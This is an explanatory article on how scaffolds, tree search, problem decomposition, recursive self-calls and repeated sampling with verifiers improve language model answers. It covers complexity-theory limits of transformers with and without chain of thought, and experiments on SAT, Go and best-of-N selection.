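# Tree search, problem decomposition and scaffolds for language models

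## What it means for a language model to answer directly

Tree search, problem decomposition and scaffolds are ways of getting better answers from a language model, a program that continues text, without training it further. A model often gets a hard question wrong when a user asks for the answer outright. The same model may get it right when a surrounding program lets it try several approaches, gives it the problem in pieces, or has it pass the pieces to fresh copies of itself. That program is the scaffold, which many developers call a harness. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys search scaffolds used in mathematics, programming, interactive planning and questions that require looking things up. Judging what a scaffold adds requires knowing what the model does without it.

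### Text, one token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the vocabulary cut down to four words. After "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

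Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so the same input yields the same output. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and "that" then comes up about once in twelve draws. A setting known as temperature, written τ, governs how adventurous the draw is. The network produces a raw score u for each token, and the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

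The figures above hold at τ = 1. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1, where "that" almost never appears. Because of sampling, a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Developers do not always control τ. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells them to remove the setting from requests in which the model reasons before answering.

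A language model generates each token with one pass through its network. According to the research group Epoch AI, every active weight (a number fixed in training) contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, and attention, the mechanism by which the model uses earlier text, adds more. A model with 30 billion active weights therefore performs at least 60 billion operations per token, whether the token is a comma or the answer to an exam question. Amii's *Chain of Thought Explained* (2026) contrasts 5 + 5 with 5 × (67 + 99) / 700 + 4/5. The second takes more working out, but the model has a set number of operations for its next word in either case.

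A longer input increases the total computation, because attention has more text to cover, but it adds no successive steps. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, treat one forward pass as a circuit of constant depth. More input widens the circuit, but the computation gets deeper only when the model writes a token and then reads it back. Some designs, including looped transformers, are exceptions because they can take further internal steps before they emit a token (*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, 2025).

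A model's context window is the text it can read at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. The window holds the prompt, any attached documents, the model's written reasoning and its answer. Each new call starts with an empty window, so the model can read nothing from earlier calls except what the scaffold pastes in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that 2026 model, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output.

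### One sum, three set-ups

A language model answers directly when it writes no intermediate steps, so the first thing it writes is the start of the result. If it is asked for 47 × 86, which is 4,042, it has to work out the leading digit before it writes anything. That digit depends on both partial products, because 40 × 86 is only 3,440 and adding 7 × 86, or 602, brings the total past 4,000. A strong model may well manage this with numbers this small, but multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes much more of the same kind of computation.

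In a single call with a chain of thought, the model first writes that 40 × 86 = 3,440, then that 7 × 86 = 602, and then adds the two. This is still one ordinary run of one model, but dozens of passes come before the answer, and each can use the text produced by earlier ones. The final step is then a simple addition. If the model writes 612 instead of 602, it will probably answer 4,052 unless it corrects the mistake. Wei and colleagues make the same criticism of chains of thought in general, that a single sequence of text leaves little room to recover from an early mistake.

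A scaffold spreads the work over several calls. One program might send 40 × 86 to the model in one call and 7 × 86 in another, then pass both results to a third call for the addition. Another might ask for the whole product ten times and keep an answer that gives 86 when divided by 47. The division is a verifier, a way to check a finished answer. If ordinary code does the division or the addition, part of the calculation happens outside the model. Both programs also use more inference compute (the computation that goes into running a model) than one direct answer. Simply comparing results with and without the scaffold therefore measures the combined effect of a better procedure, more computation and, in some cases, an outside tool.

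Writing out the steps can greatly improve accuracy even without a scaffold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports an early result, from around 2022, in which it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 16% to 47%. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) compared the two ways of answering on three small open models, capping direct answers on GSM8K at 32 tokens. The smallest model, Qwen-2.5-7B, scored 23.1% when it answered directly and 91.1% when it wrote out the steps.

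Telling a language model to answer directly does not always stop it from writing out its reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open-weight models to give the final answer and show no working under any circumstances. The models still answered at length a third of the time. The researchers then forced direct answers by writing the opening of each answer themselves and cutting the model off after 16 tokens. On competition mathematics, the most accurate model they tested, Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from a chain of thought compared with the requested direct answers, and 16.0 points compared with the forced ones. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined, nothing had stopped the model from reasoning in the direct-answer condition, so some of the reported gains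 from chain of thought are probably too small.

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, which has made direct answers even rarer. GPT-6 Astra's lowest reasoning setting is "low", and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists reasoning as always on for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The fair baseline for a scaffold that uses such a model is a single call to the model, including its chain of thought.

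### Five reasons for failure

Some questions need more successive steps than one pass contains. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) shows this on GPT-5.2 with tasks such as deciding which of two symbols is more frequent in a list. With reasoning off, accuracy fell quickly to chance as the lists grew. With reasoning on, it stayed near perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens rose in proportion to the size of the problem. The models could find the largest number in a list almost perfectly without reasoning. In an experiment by He and colleagues, open reasoning models wrote out their chains of reasoning on competition mathematics, and the researchers erased the chains before the models answered. Accuracy fell by 0.52 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, since the models could still read the results, often including the answer itself.

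A model may also be able to give the right answer but seldom do so. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.05 to the right answer, 4,042, and 0.6 to a wrong answer, 4,052. Greedy decoding over whole answers would return 4,052 every time. Sampling would return 4,042 about once in twenty calls, which is good enough for anyone who can recognise it as correct. Otherwise, 4,052 would look like the best choice because it would be by far the most common answer.

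A model can fail at a long task even when no single step is too hard for it. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and nothing corrects them. Such failures are easy to confuse with a shortage of computation. Kurtulush recalls that the accuracy of Codex, a programming model from 2021, fell by a factor of two to three with each operation added to a chain, and takes this as a sign that the model had too few successive steps available. Independent errors would also make accuracy fall by a constant factor per operation, so we can't tell from the curve alone which explanation is right.

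An input can also be too long for the context window, in which case Anthropic's interface rejects the prompt with an error message. Even before that limit, accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, which Anthropic's documentation calls "context rot". A scaffold can divide a long input among several calls, but this helps only if the pieces, read separately, still provide the information needed to answer the question.

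Missing knowledge is a different kind of obstacle. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of GPT-6 Astra, so the model's weights don't contain the winner of an election held in May 2026, and rearranging the calls to the model won't supply the name. A web search can supply it, but only by bringing in information from outside. By contrast, the model can work out 47 × 86 even if it has never seen the result. Kurtulush's figures for two multiple-choice tests, which Kurtulush treats as mostly a matter of recall, are consistent with this. The three models scored between 69% and 95% when answering directly, and a chain of thought added at most 4.6 points. Kurtulush cautions that the models may have seen some of these questions in training, which would inflate the direct scores.

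### Alternatives and parts

One of the two programs for 47 × 86 made the same request ten times, and the other split the multiplication into parts. An AND/OR tree, an old device from artificial intelligence, can represent both approaches. The problem is at the root, and subproblems branch off below it. The branches under an OR node are alternatives, so only one has to succeed, as in search. Under an AND node, the branches are parts of the problem and all of them must succeed, as in decomposition. A branch succeeds when it reduces to things already known and fails when no method applies, and these results pass back up to the root.

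Real solutions mix the two. Suppose the task is to prove that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n from 0 upwards. A solver might consider these routes, any one of which would do:

- Induction, which needs two parts:
  - the claim holds for n = 0;
  - if it holds for n, it holds for n + 1.
- Factoring the expression into (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), which also needs two parts:
  - one of the three factors is even;
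  - one of the three factors is a multiple of 3.
- Testing one value of n after another.

Testing never finishes, so a solver that starts with it has to abandon the branch and return to the root. Factoring works because three consecutive numbers always include an even number and a multiple of 3, so their product is divisible by both 2 and 3, and therefore by 6. The proof needs both parts, and each part can also have alternative solutions. To find the multiple of 3, the solver can use the fact about consecutive numbers or check the remainders 0, 1 and 2 that n may leave when divided by 3. Checking the remainders is another AND, because all three cases must hold.

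An extra branch under an OR node adds a chance of success, and a bad one wastes only the effort spent on it, provided something recognises that it is bad. Under an AND node, where every branch must succeed, an extra branch adds a way to fail. The tree doesn't determine the order of work, so a program may follow one branch to its end or advance several side by side.

### The random generator

Given unlimited time and a verifier that recognises correct answers without error, a program that writes random characters could solve any problem whose answer someone can write down and check. If it writes four digits at a time, it needs 10,000 attempts on average to find that 47 × 86 is 4,042. A proof 200 characters long in an alphabet of 50 symbols is one of about 10^340 possible strings. No computer could try them all, but with unlimited time the program would find the proof. It would even find a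 stranger's birthday in a few hundred guesses, though in that case the information about the date clearly comes from the verifier.

A model that writes the same proof once in a hundred samples has done nearly all the narrowing itself. Actual systems fall in between, and it is harder to tell how much the model contributed. In 2023 *Tree of Thoughts* reported results on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles with a chain of thought and 74% inside a search scaffold. The model was the same, so the gain came from the scaffold, through some mixture of better procedure and additional calls. Anthropic described the opposite case in June 2026. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game Pokémon FireRed even in harnesses that supplied extra tools, whereas Claude Fable 5 finished it in a minimal harness that showed it only the screen.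 Both GPT-4 with its search and Claude Fable 5 with its screenshots count as systems that solved the problem, and given enough time the random generator would too. Judging the model's contribution therefore also requires knowing how many attempts the system made and how the right one was selected.

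## What step-by-step and recursive computation can reach in principle

Even the random generator succeeds with unlimited time, so a useful comparison of methods has to limit something, such as time, memory or the amount of text a model can read at once. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, sorts problems into classes by how the resources they need grow with the length n of the input. Its results on language models mostly concern transformers, the type of network that most language models use. These results show what a transformer could compute with suitable weights and what it could not compute with any weights, but they don't show that training will find suitable weights.

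### The limits of a direct answer

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on their earlier proof that everything a transformer can compute in one pass lies in a class called TC⁰. This class contains what can be computed by circuits whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length n, for example as n² or n³, and whose depth, the longest path from input to output, stays constant. Each gate can have any number of inputs and tests whether all, any or most of them are on. A transformer's depth is also constant in a single pass.

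Suppose someone shuffles five cups n times and asks where each cup ended up. Following the shuffles one by one takes n rounds. It is faster to combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 shuffles, and the number of rounds grows as the logarithm of n. The class NC¹ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of logarithmic depth in which each gate has two inputs. Most theorists believe that some problems in NC¹ are outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can answer the cup question directly for lists of shuffles of every length.

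*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves similar limits for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime. On the same assumption about the two classes, a transformer of fixed depth that answers these problems directly must grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. This is because a constant number of parallel rounds cannot do all the arithmetic, not because the total amount is too large.

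These are worst-case results, so a model could in theory fail on a few inputs and succeed on nearly all the others. Work by He and colleagues rules this out for a version of the cup problem with 60 possible outcomes. On long random lists, a direct answer does no better than guessing, even with filler text in place of the reasoning. This result, too, can hold only if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. They also trained small transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 items. Models that had learned to write out the running result solved every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased it. Models trained without written steps solved only short lists, although extra layers let them handle somewhat longer ones.

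### What written steps add

The standard theoretical model of a computer is the Turing machine, which follows a fixed set of rules as it reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can simulate t steps of such a machine by writing t tokens. Each token records one step's changes: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer can recover a cell's current content from these records by using attention to find the latest token that records a write to that cell.

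There is also a limit in the other direction. With an input of n tokens and t written ones, the transformer makes n + t passes, and each looks back over at most n + t tokens. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate the transformer in roughly (n + t)² steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Merrill and Sabharwal obtain

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) is the set that a transformer can solve after writing t tokens. The symbol ⊆ means that the set on its right contains everything in the set on its left. The number of written steps makes a large difference:

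| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory, about enough for a few counters (the class L) |
| Proportional to n | The cup problem and everything else that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, plus some harder problems |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time (the class P) |

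Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which log n steps would help, where n is the input length. For an input of a thousand tokens, log n steps are about ten tokens of reasoning.

Feng and colleagues show that a transformer with five layers can evaluate arithmetic expressions of any length if it writes an ordinary derivation that simplifies one operation at a time. Four layers are enough for the linear equations. Written steps also suffice for many problems in dynamic programming, which solves subproblems in order and reuses their answers. In their experiments, transformers that predicted answers directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. Transformers of the same kind learned to write correct solutions when trained on enough worked examples, even for inputs longer than those in training.

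### A model that calls itself

A chain of thought keeps everything it contains, so a long computation eventually fills the context window. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, analyse a model that can instead hand subproblems to fresh copies of itself. (The system called Recursive Language Models, which handles long inputs through code, is a different piece of work.) Their scaffold obeys two commands:

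- **Call.** The model writes a subproblem between two markers. The scaffold pauses the current context, removes the request from it and opens a new context that contains only the subproblem.
- **Return.** The model writes an answer between two other markers. The scaffold deletes the current context, including all its working, and adds the answer to the end of the context that made the call.

The contexts form a stack, and the model reads only the top one. A copy can make its own calls, which add further contexts. The run ends when the original context returns an answer.

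A puzzle from the paper, slightly shortened, shows the stack at work. Alice and Carol are each deciding whether to join a project, and the question is whether any combination of decisions meets four conditions:

1. Alice joins or Carol does not.
2. Alice does not join or Carol does.
3. Alice joins or Carol does.
4. Alice does not join or Carol does not.

| Step | Stack, with the active context last | What the model does |
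|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puzzle | Calls "Alice joins" |
| 2 | Puzzle → Alice joins | Sees that condition 2 now requires Carol, and calls "Alice and Carol join" |
| 3 | Puzzle → Alice joins → Alice and Carol join | Finds that condition 4 fails, and returns No |
| 4 | Puzzle → Alice joins (No) | Has no other option for Carol, and returns No |
| 5 | Puzzle (Alice joins: No) | Calls "Alice does not join" |

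The remaining branch also fails, because condition 3 then requires Carol to join and condition 1 forbids it, so the original context returns No. For puzzles like this, the researchers changed the basic rules slightly so that every context also shows the full puzzle and a paused context keeps a record of the question it passed on.

At step 3 the stack holds three contexts, but the model reads only one. Yang and colleagues call the total length of the stack the global space and the length of the longest context the local space. With 20 people and, say, 200 tokens per context, the stack might reach 21 contexts and 4,200 tokens, while the model never reads more than 200 tokens at a time. A chain of thought that kept a record of the whole search might have to hold up to 2²⁰ combinations, about a million.

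### What a context of length S can reach

Yang and colleagues fix the local space at S tokens, where S is at least the input length, and ask which problems can be solved. They do not limit global space or, in the main results, running time.

| Method | Problems within reach | Class if S is polynomial in n |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought in one context | All that take about S steps, and none that need more than about S² | P |
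| Summarising, or recursion to a fixed depth | Those solvable with about S units of memory, however long they take | PSPACE |
| Recursion to any depth | Those solvable in a number of steps exponential in S | EXPTIME |

Computer scientists have proved that EXPTIME contains problems outside P, and widely believe that it also contains problems outside PSPACE.

The result for a plain chain of thought follows from one by Merrill and Sabharwal. Nothing leaves the context, so S also limits the number of steps.

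A model can free up room in its context by simulating a batch of steps, writing a snapshot of the machine's current tape and state, discarding the rest and continuing from the snapshot. The run can then last far longer than S steps, provided that the snapshot always fits. Recursion can do the same with a stack of only two contexts. One context simulates a batch and returns a snapshot, and a new context replaces it and starts from that snapshot. A larger fixed number of contexts gives no further advantage, because an ordinary computer could store them all in memory proportional to S.

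With deep recursion, no context has to hold a snapshot of the whole tape. Suppose we want to know which symbol is in cell p at time t. If the machine's head was elsewhere at time t − 1, the symbol is the same as it was then. Otherwise it is whatever the machine wrote, which depends on the machine's state and the symbol it read at time t − 1. Each question thus leads to a few questions about the previous step, and so on back to time 0, when the tape holds just the input. Each context needs only the input, the numbers t and p, and a few returned answers. Twenty binary digits are enough to refer to step 1,000,000, so a context of length S can handle exponentially many steps in S.

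Practical scaffolds are usually more elaborate than simple calls and returns. They may use several models, call tools or have one model check another's work. Yang and colleagues prove that no such system can solve problems that simple calls and returns can't, given the same limits on recursion depth and on the text each call holds. If a call can hold at most L symbols, the number of different possible calls is at most exponential in L. A program could list them all in a table and go through it repeatedly, filling in each answer once the answers it depends on are there. Each pass fills at least one row until no more can be filled, so the program finishes in exponential time, and plain recursion can already solve any problem solvable in exponential time.

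The proof assumes that the models and tools do not exceed this limit. A tool that did would extend what any scaffold using it could compute. Even if two scaffolds are equal in this sense, one may still be far faster, cheaper or more accurate than the other.

### Experiments with satisfiability and Go

The Alice and Carol puzzle is an instance of satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any combination of yes-or-no choices meets every condition, or clause, in a list. Yang and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model with 3 billion weights, on the recorded steps of a standard search algorithm in the call-and-return format. They trained it on easy puzzles (4 to 19 clauses) and medium ones (20 to 30), and also tested it on hard ones (31 to 50).

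| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive model, 3B | 98% | 95% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0% | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 65.1% | 58.1% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 55.2% | 48.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from recursion. The small model was trained specifically on the algorithm that solves these puzzles, while the larger models, all from 2025 or earlier, received only a prompt, and their scores come from a previously published benchmark. Yang and colleagues report no version of the small model that had learned to carry out the same searches in one long chain of thought. On hard puzzles, the small model's 64% score is probably better than guessing but far from reliable, with a margin of error of about nine points either way because they tested only 100 puzzles per level.

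The Go experiment is a fairer test because the training was matched. The task was to decide whether the player to move on a 4×4 board can force a win. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one, so a proof alternates between OR and AND nodes. An exact solver generated the proofs, and three transformers with 3.18 million weights each learned the same proofs in different formats. One learned them as a single chain of thought. Another used PENCIL, which stays in one context but replaces each finished subproof with its result. The third used recursive calls.

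| Format | Proofs similar to those in training | Longer proofs | Longest text read at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 tokens |
| PENCIL | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 tokens |
| Recursive calls | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 tokens |

The last column comes from the proofs similar to those in training. For the test on longer proofs, the researchers trained on the shortest proofs, which averaged 677 tokens when written out as a single text, and tested on the longest, which averaged 6,956.

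The percentages measure how often a model predicted every token of a proof correctly when given the correct text before each one, which is narrower than solving the game. The model's own mistakes therefore never affected what it read later. The researchers also had the models continue from their own output on 256 positions similar to those in training. The chain-of-thought model named the right winner 96.9% of the time and the recursive model 99.2%. When the researchers also required a valid proof, the figures were 81.6% and 96.9%. They report no such runs on the longer searches.

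The theorems can't explain these gaps. They concern problems that grow without limit, whereas a 4×4 board is a single finite problem, and the solver could write out its proofs as ordinary text. The advantage must come from what the models learned.

### Problems longer than those in training

In September 2026, the same three researchers and David McAllester took up that question in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They trained six-layer transformers to evaluate nested expressions modulo 10, such as add(square(double(2)), 1). Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which is 6 modulo 10, and adding 1 gives 7. When the recursive model squares 4, its context contains only that subproblem, whereas the context of a chain-of-thought model trained on the same computation contains everything written so far.

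On new expressions similar to those in training, the recursive model needed fewer examples to reach high accuracy, but the chain-of-thought model caught up. The researchers also prove that a transformer reading the full text can identify the part that belongs to the current subproblem and ignore the rest, if it has a few extra layers and is larger by a constant factor. The extra text therefore does little harm as long as the test resembles the training data.

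The researchers trained both models on computations of up to 595 tokens, and both were almost perfect within that range. At 1.25 to 1.5 times that limit, the recursive model still scored 99.3%, while the chain-of-thought model fell to 24.5%. Beyond five times the limit, the recursive model scored 76.4% and the chain-of-thought model 9.7%. The recursive model's score declined where individual subproblems were longer than any in training.

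Their explanation is that the full text contains shortcuts. For example, an earlier value may happen to match the final answer throughout the training data, and copying it is simpler than computing the answer. To test this, they planted six such cues that were reliable in training but misleading in the test. The chain-of-thought models scored at most 14.7%, and between 69.7% and 99.3% of their answers matched the planted cue's prediction. The recursive models, which couldn't see the cues, scored at least 86.0%.

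*How Recursive Language Models Generalize*, a short summary of the work, suggests that reliable agents may need restrictions on what they see. The experiments support this for small transformers trained from scratch on artificial expressions. Large models have trained on far more varied text, and whether they rely on similar shortcuts in long chains of thought is untested. The theory guarantees that a model that learned to handle a subproblem correctly in training will handle it correctly inside any larger problem, but this guarantee doesn't cover subproblems absent from training.

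### From possible to practical

The upper limits apply to every transformer that fits the definitions, however it was trained. The positive results are weaker, because they show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their constructions do not imply that a model can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. The proofs for recursive models build a separate transformer for each problem, with the rules of the relevant Turing machine written into its weights. They also assume an idealised form of attention that picks out exactly the right tokens. A general-purpose model has to find a suitable decomposition itself, whereas an existing algorithm supplied one in the SAT and Go experiments.

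Recursion reduces the amount of text in view at once, but not the total work. A problem that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps is hopeless in practice even if each step fits into a short context. The basic construction adds work because it recomputes the same answers many times. For a machine that runs for T steps, the bound on the number of calls grows as 4ᵀ, which is about a trillion for 20 steps. Storing answers for reuse removes most of the repetition, but the store may need exponentially many entries.

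The constructions also assume that no call makes a mistake. In the Alice and Carol puzzle, a single wrong Yes at step 3 would have passed through both paused contexts and become the final answer. Yang and colleagues point out that an equally long chain of thought has the same risk, and that deleting a subproblem's working at least keeps faulty reasoning out of later contexts. The wrong answer still reaches those contexts, so deep recursion needs very accurate calls or some way to catch errors.

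Finally, S can't be smaller than what a call has to read. If one sentence in a million-token archive holds the answer, the theorems don't help a recursive model with a 10,000-token context until that sentence is in its context. The basic model has no command for loading it, so a scaffold would have to add one.

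## Sampling many answers and choosing among them

Repeated sampling, the simplest way to deal with a model's mistakes, draws several complete answers to the same question independently and then picks one. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes it as the most common way to use extra inference compute. It requires no plan for solving the problem, which makes it the natural baseline for more elaborate scaffolds. For example, a tree search that uses as much compute as 100 separate answers has to do better than sampling those answers and choosing among them with the same verifier.

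### Coverage

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each try. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k answers is right:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each sample has a probability p = 1% of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 10% with ten samples, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. For any small p, it takes about 1/p samples to reach 63% and 3/p to reach 95%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two conditions for treating this chance as a success rate. The samples must be independent, and something must pick out the right answer without error.

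The formula applies to one question at a time. If p is 50% for half the questions on a test and 0.1% for the rest, the model scores about 25% with one try each. With p = 25%, the formula gives 94% coverage after ten tries, but the true figure is about 50%, because ten tries solve nearly all the easy questions and almost none of the hard ones. Coverage reaches only 82% after 1,000 tries.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. They drew 10,000 samples per problem on four of the sets. The fifth was SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, where they made 250 attempts per issue, each a whole session with editing tools.

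| Model and task | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M, competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |

At the time, the best system that made one attempt per issue solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite. Sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But none of the Pythia models, a family of small open models, solved any of the programming contest problems, even after 10,000 samples.

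In the SWE-bench experiment, Brown and colleagues used the same tests to accept solutions and to score them. A programmer fixing a new bug would need equally good tests to get the same benefit. For 11.3% of the issues, even these tests could give different results on the same code, but coverage was similar when they left those issues out.

### Ways of choosing

The MATH problems come with no tests that a scaffold could run. On these, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, but accuracy with the best of three common selection methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. So for more than half the problems, at least one sample had the right final answer, but the scaffold returned a wrong one.

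**Majority voting** returns the most common final answer. It can be much more accurate than a single sample. If 30% of the samples are right and the other 70% are scattered over many different wrong answers, a large vote almost always returns the right one. But if a single wrong answer makes up 35%, a large vote almost always returns that instead. Extra samples only make the vote more likely to return the model's most probable answer, so accuracy levels off. Scores had not yet levelled off in *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems with several images each, where they rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples up to 16, the most tested. Voting also requires answers that can be compared automatically, and two correct programs or proofs rarely match word for word. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes how AlphaCode, an early system for programming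 contests, dealt with this by grouping programs that behaved alike.

**A reward model** is a model trained to score answers, and best-of-N sampling returns the answer with the highest score. Unlike a vote, it can pick a right answer that occurs only once. The danger is that a large sample is also more likely to include a wrong answer that the reward model badly overrates. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If both kinds of score follow normal distributions, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

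n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² )

samples, where μ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. This applies when right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more. Suppose right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The crossover then comes at about 7 samples. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, it comes at about 3,000. In both cases accuracy eventually falls towards zero. Even when the right answers win in the long run, the failure rate falls much more slowly than it would with perfect selection.

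Better judges can recover some of the loss. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports that judging the candidates together, rather than one by one, raised accuracy with 64 samples by up to 6%. Judges can usually draw on the reasoning behind a correct answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that led to right answers on grade-school problems and found that 96 were sound.

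**An exact verifier**, such as a proof checker, never accepts a wrong answer. Selection fails only if no sample is right or the verifier rejects every right one, so drawing more samples never lowers the chance of success.

### A verifier that is sometimes wrong

Most verifiers are less reliable than a proof checker. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, the verifier passes all of these, and it also passes 1% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 samples, 100 are right and pass, while 9,900 are wrong and 99 of those pass. An accepted answer is therefore right in 100 cases out of 199, or 50.3%. If f is the share of wrong answers that pass, the general formula is

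P(right | accepted) = p / (p + (1 − p) f)

Drawing more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept an answer, with a probability of 87% after 100 samples and 99.8% after 300, but it does not make the accepted answer more likely to be correct. On a harder question with p = 0.1%, the accepted answer is correct only 9% of the time.

A second check with the same error rate would raise the 50.3% to 99% if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Running the same tests again would not help, because they will generally miss the same bugs every time. The calculation also assumes that the scaffold returns the first accepted answer. If the accepted wrong answers all differ from one another, a vote among the accepted answers can do much better.

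Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on two sets of simple programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether accepted programs were correct. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list, and one solution also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

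Weaker models wrote more of these false positives. For some of them, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling could match GPT-4o's accuracy. The researchers gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty of 4, and did not count computation. The best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, because models solve the easy tasks within a few tries and later attempts go to harder tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. This effect was much weaker for some models, which allowed more attempts when the penalty for false positives was small.

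### Dividing a budget

A scaffold can also use its compute for revision, showing the model its earlier answers and asking for a better one. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared revision with sampling on the MATH benchmark, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 that they had trained to revise. The model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next step, so the scaffold chose among all the versions instead of returning the last.

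The best way to divide the budget between revisions and fresh starts depended on a question's difficulty, which the researchers measured by how often the model answered it correctly in 2,048 samples. Easy questions did best when the whole budget went to revision, probably because the first attempt was already close. Harder ones did best with a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. Choosing the division separately for each level of difficulty, which the researchers call compute-optimal scaling, matched or beat ordinary best-of-N with up to four times less computation, for example 64 samples instead of 256. This comparison leaves out the computation used to estimate difficulty, which was far larger than the budget itself, so a practical scaffold would need a way to estimate difficulty with less computation.

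Snell and colleagues also compared sampling and revision on the small model with using a model about 14 times larger, keeping total compute for training and inference equal. If developers expect to generate 0.16 times as many tokens as were used in training, the small model can use about 258 times its normal inference compute. At a ratio of 22, it can use only about 16 times. Sampling and revision generally worked better on easy questions or at the low ratio, while the larger model was usually better on hard questions or at the high ratio. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the questions.

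The 2026 study of overtraining adds the training budget to the comparison. It concludes that repeated sampling favours overtraining, or training a smaller model on more data than would be best if training were the only use of compute.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers typically train a reasoning model by sampling answers, checking them, and adjusting the weights to make successful answers more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It could only make the model produce on the first try what it previously produced on the hundredth, or it could also lead to solutions that the base model (the model before this training) would practically never find.

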